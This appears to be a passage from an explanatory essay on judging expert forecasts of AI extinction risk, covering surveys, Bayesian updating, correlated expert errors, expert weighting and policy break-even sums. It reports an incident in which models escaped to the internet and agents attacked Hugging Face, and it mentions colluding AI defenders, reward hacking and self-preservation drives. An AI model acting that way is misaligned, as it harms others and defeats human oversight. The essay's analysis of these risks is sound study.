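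Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of 1,000 AI researchers are very worried about extinction. If 30% of the worried ones go into safety work and 1% of the others do, the safety teams will have 30 worried members and 9 others. About 77% of safety staff will be very worried, compared with 10% of the whole profession, even if nobody learns anything alarming on the job. Selection can also make an AI company's staff seem calmer than the field, because the people who are most afraid may refuse to work there or may leave, as Coxon did.

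Other pressures lead people to play down a danger. Coxon said that executives chose their words to sound sensible in the press, and NASA's managers estimated a far lower risk for the Shuttle than their engineers did. If employees usually suffer for alarming the public, their warnings are stronger evidence than they would otherwise be, and their employer's reassurances are weaker. If warnings help to sell shares, the opposite is true. Both pressures probably exist at the same companies, and nobody has measured which is greater.

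Narayanan and Kapoor know that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk. They leave those reasons out because they think the burden of proof lies with the people using high estimates to justify limits on freedom. That may be a good rule for making laws, but estimating the size of the risk requires considering why forecasts might be too low as well as too high.

### What AI experts know about the danger

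If the experts who understand the case for danger are the most worried, that might be a reason to trust them over their colleagues. To test whether they are, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who had published research, taken graduate courses or worked in machine learning. About two-thirds were academics and 9% were safety researchers.

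In the survey, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% also agreed that people generally overstate those risks, which weakens the first result. Many respondents were also unfamiliar with *instrumental convergence*, the idea behind Omohundro's argument that systems with different goals will seek the same things, such as resources and survival. The detailed results show that only 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Field's abstract incorrectly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.

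The least concerned people tended to know the least about ideas such as scalable oversight (ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors). Of those who knew about scalable oversight, 15% thought that people could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the research.

Worry could also lead to knowledge, because people who fear a danger tend to read about it. People who know astrology's vocabulary are probably more likely to believe in it, but that isn't evidence that astrology is true. Many experts may also have known the idea without knowing its name, since 51% agreed that advanced systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

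The link was also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Most of this correlation may come from the few safety researchers, who knew the terms and were much more worried than the others. If they scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, the gap between the two groups would alone create a correlation of about −0.17.

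Field also ran a small experiment in which each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were about the dangers of advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. None changed people's views by a statistically significant amount. This is some evidence against the idea that ignorance keeps experts calm, but the texts took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey. A course lasting several weeks, with places assigned at random, would be a much better test. It would also need a more representative sample, since only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied.

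### From a warning to a number

Suppose a reader gives a 1% chance to the claim that AI will kill everyone this century. An AI researcher then says publicly that it probably will. The reader thinks the researcher would say so 60% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 3:

1 to 99 × 3 = 3 to 99, or about 2.9%

The warning nearly triples the reader's estimate, to 3%, which is still far below the researcher's. Someone who started at 10% would move to 25%. People who agree completely about how strong a warning is as evidence can therefore still disagree about the danger after hearing it.

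The reader also has to count the researchers who did not give a warning. On the same assumptions, a researcher stays quiet or disagrees 40% of the time if the claim is true and 80% of the time if it is false, so each researcher who doesn't warn halves the odds that the claim is true. If the claim is false, the reader should still expect two researchers out of ten to give the warning, and news reports mostly quote those two. Field notes that well-known researchers disagree widely, with Roman Yampolskiy putting the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99% and Yann LeCun considering it effectively zero.

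If five researchers gave the warning and nobody disagreed, multiplying the odds by 3 for each researcher would raise the reader's estimate from 1% to 71%. That would be correct only if the five had reached their opinions independently.

### A hundred opinions that count as two

Experts on the same subject usually share some of their errors because they have read the same papers and talked to the same people. An average cancels out the errors that belong to individuals, but it keeps the ones they share. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* equally accurate experts carries as much information as this many independent ones:

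n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For 100 experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, the equivalent number of independent experts is 100 ÷ 50.5, or about 2. Half the variance of each expert's error is common to all of them, and adding experts will not remove it. The table gives the equivalent number of independent experts.

| Correlation between errors | 10 experts | 100 experts | 1,000 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
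| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If a hundred warnings count as two, and each has a likelihood ratio of 3, the reader in the last example should go from 1% to about 8%. This is only a rough guide, because the formula applies to averages of estimates, and nobody knows the real correlation for forecasts of extinction, since measuring it would require knowing the right answer.

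Coxon, Hubinger and Marks all worked at Anthropic and saw many of the same results, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. The same applies to superforecasters, who often discuss their forecasts with one another. If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, an equally accurate outsider with independent errors would add about half as much information as the first hundred experts combined. A government that has already heard from ten alignment researchers might therefore learn more from someone who runs a power grid than from an eleventh researcher.

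### Testing the experts first

An analyst can give more weight to experts who do well on a test. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known way of doing this at Delft University of Technology. The analyst asks each expert questions from their own field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The true answer should fall below the low figure 5% of the time, below the middle figure half the time and above the high figure 5% of the time.

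Here are invented results for two experts who each answered 20 questions.

| Where the true answer fell | Expected | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low figure | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Between the low and middle figures | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Between the middle and high figures | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| Above the high figure | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Expert B was far too confident, since 12 of the 20 true answers fell outside B's ranges. Cooke's calibration score is the approximate chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would match the expected pattern as badly as this expert did, or worse. The score is 0.97 for A and about one in a million for B. The analyst multiplies it by a second score, which rewards narrow ranges, to get the expert's weight. B gets almost no weight, even if B's ranges are narrower than A's. The analyst then uses the weights to combine the experts' answers to the real question.

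This works only if accuracy on the test questions predicts accuracy on the real one. A volcanologist's estimates for past eruptions are a reasonable test of their estimate for the next. For extinction from AI, the obvious test questions are about subjects such as benchmark scores and prices. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on such questions had almost no correlation with views on long-range risks, so weights based on them could favour one side of the dispute for no good reason.

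Narayanan and Kapoor think that no one could tell from a forecaster's record whether the forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who both always know the true probability of an event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. If the two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the accurate one would get the better score under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

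Those numbers are so large because the forecasters answer different questions, and hardly any of them are about rare events. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all with true probabilities below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough under the first scoring rule. Researchers could perhaps collect that many questions about rare accidents and cyberattacks, but not about extinction.

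When experts have no useful track record, Strigini suggests asking whether they can explain how they used the evidence, so that others can check their reasoning. Hubinger's public post included a number but no such explanation.

### Comparing the forecast with other evidence

A forecast of extinction is a summary of other evidence, and a reader can look at much of that evidence directly.

| Evidence | What it is good for | Main weakness for extinction from AI |
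|---|---|---|
| Base rates | a starting point | depend on which past cases seem comparable |
| Incidents | what existing systems do outside tests | few, and mixed up with human mistakes |
| Experiments | what makes a system behave badly | artificial, and limited to existing systems |
| Arguments about mechanisms | systems that nobody has built yet | untested steps |
| Expert forecasts | knowledge that experts have not published | may repeat the other four |

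Scientists can credibly estimate the risk from asteroids by combining several kinds of evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often much larger ones should happen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. No similar calculation exists for AI, because the risk depends on future inventions and on what governments do. A count of small AI accidents also can't be used to estimate how often large ones will happen, since a more capable system may fail for different reasons.

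Base rates and mechanisms sometimes support opposite forecasts. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. One group doubted the worst scenarios because the world seldom changes quickly, while the other looked at how fast the infection was spreading. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid AI progress, uses the case to argue that people should not ignore a danger just because predicting it requires assumptions. The people who focused on the spread were right about the virus, but doctors had seen many epidemics and could already count the sick. Measurements of AI's growing abilities are a good reason to expect more capable systems, but they don't show what those systems will try to do.

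Incidents need interpretation too. Ball reports that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell blames the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's poor security. Engineers had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the models a route to the internet, and they could have stopped the models at any time if they had been paying attention. That explains how the models reached the internet, but not why hundreds of agents then attacked another company. The incident is evidence both of careless people and of models that will do harm.

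Readers can easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose a reader doubles their odds of catastrophe after reading about the attack on Hugging Face, then hears an insider's warning that would normally triple them. If the warning rests entirely on the same attack, the reader should not raise their odds again. Coxon may know other things, but his answer to CNN was about a publicly reported event.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

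Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways. The first is to use past cases, as car insurers do, but AI has no suitable set of past cases. The second is to deduce the probability from a reliable theory, but nobody has such a theory of AI. The third is to rely on judgement, and they call the resulting numbers guesses.

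The guesses also vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at most at a hundredth of that. Even people who accept the same number may interpret it differently. Lina Khan, then head of an American regulator, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

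They also argue that a democratic state has to justify restrictions to the people it restricts, and should not limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. By this argument, a company that has to stop releasing its models openly deserves a better reason than a guess. They don't object to forecasts of more ordinary things, such as AI's effect on jobs, because forecasters can build a track record on those.

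One reply is that people can usefully forecast events that look unique. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined estimate of the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, less than two weeks before the invasion. But those forecasters had satellite pictures of troops, and they learned within weeks whether they were right.

AI Futures Project accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of a double standard because they take seriously the danger that AI will erode trust in society, even though nobody has a precise model of that danger either. The group also objects to the "paradoxical assumption" that people who are very unsure about a danger should act as if they were certain of safety.

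The objection is strong, because a government that does nothing is also relying on a judgement about the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. They have no reference class, theory or track record for that forecast, so by their own standard policymakers should give it little weight. An unreliable forecast leaves readers with their original estimate of the risk, which may not be low.

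Their argument about precision is stronger. Nobody can defend choosing 1% over 0.1% well enough to justify a policy that makes sense at only one of those figures, though a policy that makes sense at both could still be justified.

### Acting without an agreed probability

Believing predictions of catastrophe too readily and dismissing them can both do harm. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warns that people who blindly believe predictions of extinction will miss real risks, such as economic disruption. Ball cites the science policy expert Jack Stilgoe, who thinks such predictions can obscure present dangers like fraud. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) argue in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that industry leaders may have selfish reasons to call for a slowdown, but that dismissing the danger could still be catastrophic.

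A policy is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is higher than a break-even figure:

break-even probability = cost of the policy / (loss from the catastrophe × share of the risk that the policy removes)

As an invented example, suppose extinction counts as a loss of $8,000 trillion, or a million dollars for each person alive. A monitoring programme costs $10 billion and removes 1% of the risk, while a long halt to AI development costs $20 trillion and removes 20%.

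| Policy | Break-even probability | Median superforecaster (0.38%) | Median AI expert (3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 0.0125% | worth it | worth it |
| Long halt | 1.25% | not worth it | worth it |

The two forecasters' estimates of the danger differ by a factor of eight, but both would pay for the monitoring, so their disagreement matters only for the halt. A policy's effectiveness can matter as much as the probability. If the halt removed only 2% of the risk, the break-even probability would be 12.5%, and the AI expert would oppose it too. If it increased the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, no probability would be high enough to justify it.

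AI Futures Project and its opponents both favour openness about how companies develop AI, protection for whistleblowers, and a duty to report incidents. These measures would help against ordinary harms and produce better evidence about the large ones. In September Kapoor and Narayanan recommended several layers of protection, according to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026). Developers would keep working on alignment but also monitor their systems in case alignment fails, other organisations would use AI to detect attacks, and power and water companies would plan how to recover from an attack.

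A policy that helps when the risk is small may fail when it is large. AI Futures Project points out that using one AI to defend against another is useless if both have harmful goals, since they might cooperate. When experts disagree about the size of the risk, a policy is a safe choice only if it helps, or at least does no harm, whether the risk is small or large.

In late November 2026 OpenAI proposed something between monitoring and a halt when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits on AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, asked laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and to show that their safeguards work before each further step (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can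 get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 30% could both accept such a rule without first settling their disagreement. The first would expect laboratories to pass the tests quickly and lose little time. The second would expect some laboratories to fail, and the rule would then stop them before the dangerous step. But the rule would restrain only the laboratories that accepted it, and the two people would still have to agree before the tests on what counts as a working safeguard. Otherwise, they would probably interpret the results to fit what they already believed.

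They would also need a way to measure ability. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026), Pachocki suggested basing the limits partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). If a model always assigns a probability of one in four to the word that actually comes next, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely words.

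But perplexity doesn't measure everything that makes a model capable. Laboratories also use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at those tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a laboratory could stay within the limit while its models became more capable. Reward hacking also comes from reinforcement learning, so a limit based on perplexity alone could make one of the few failures that researchers predicted correctly in 2016 more common.
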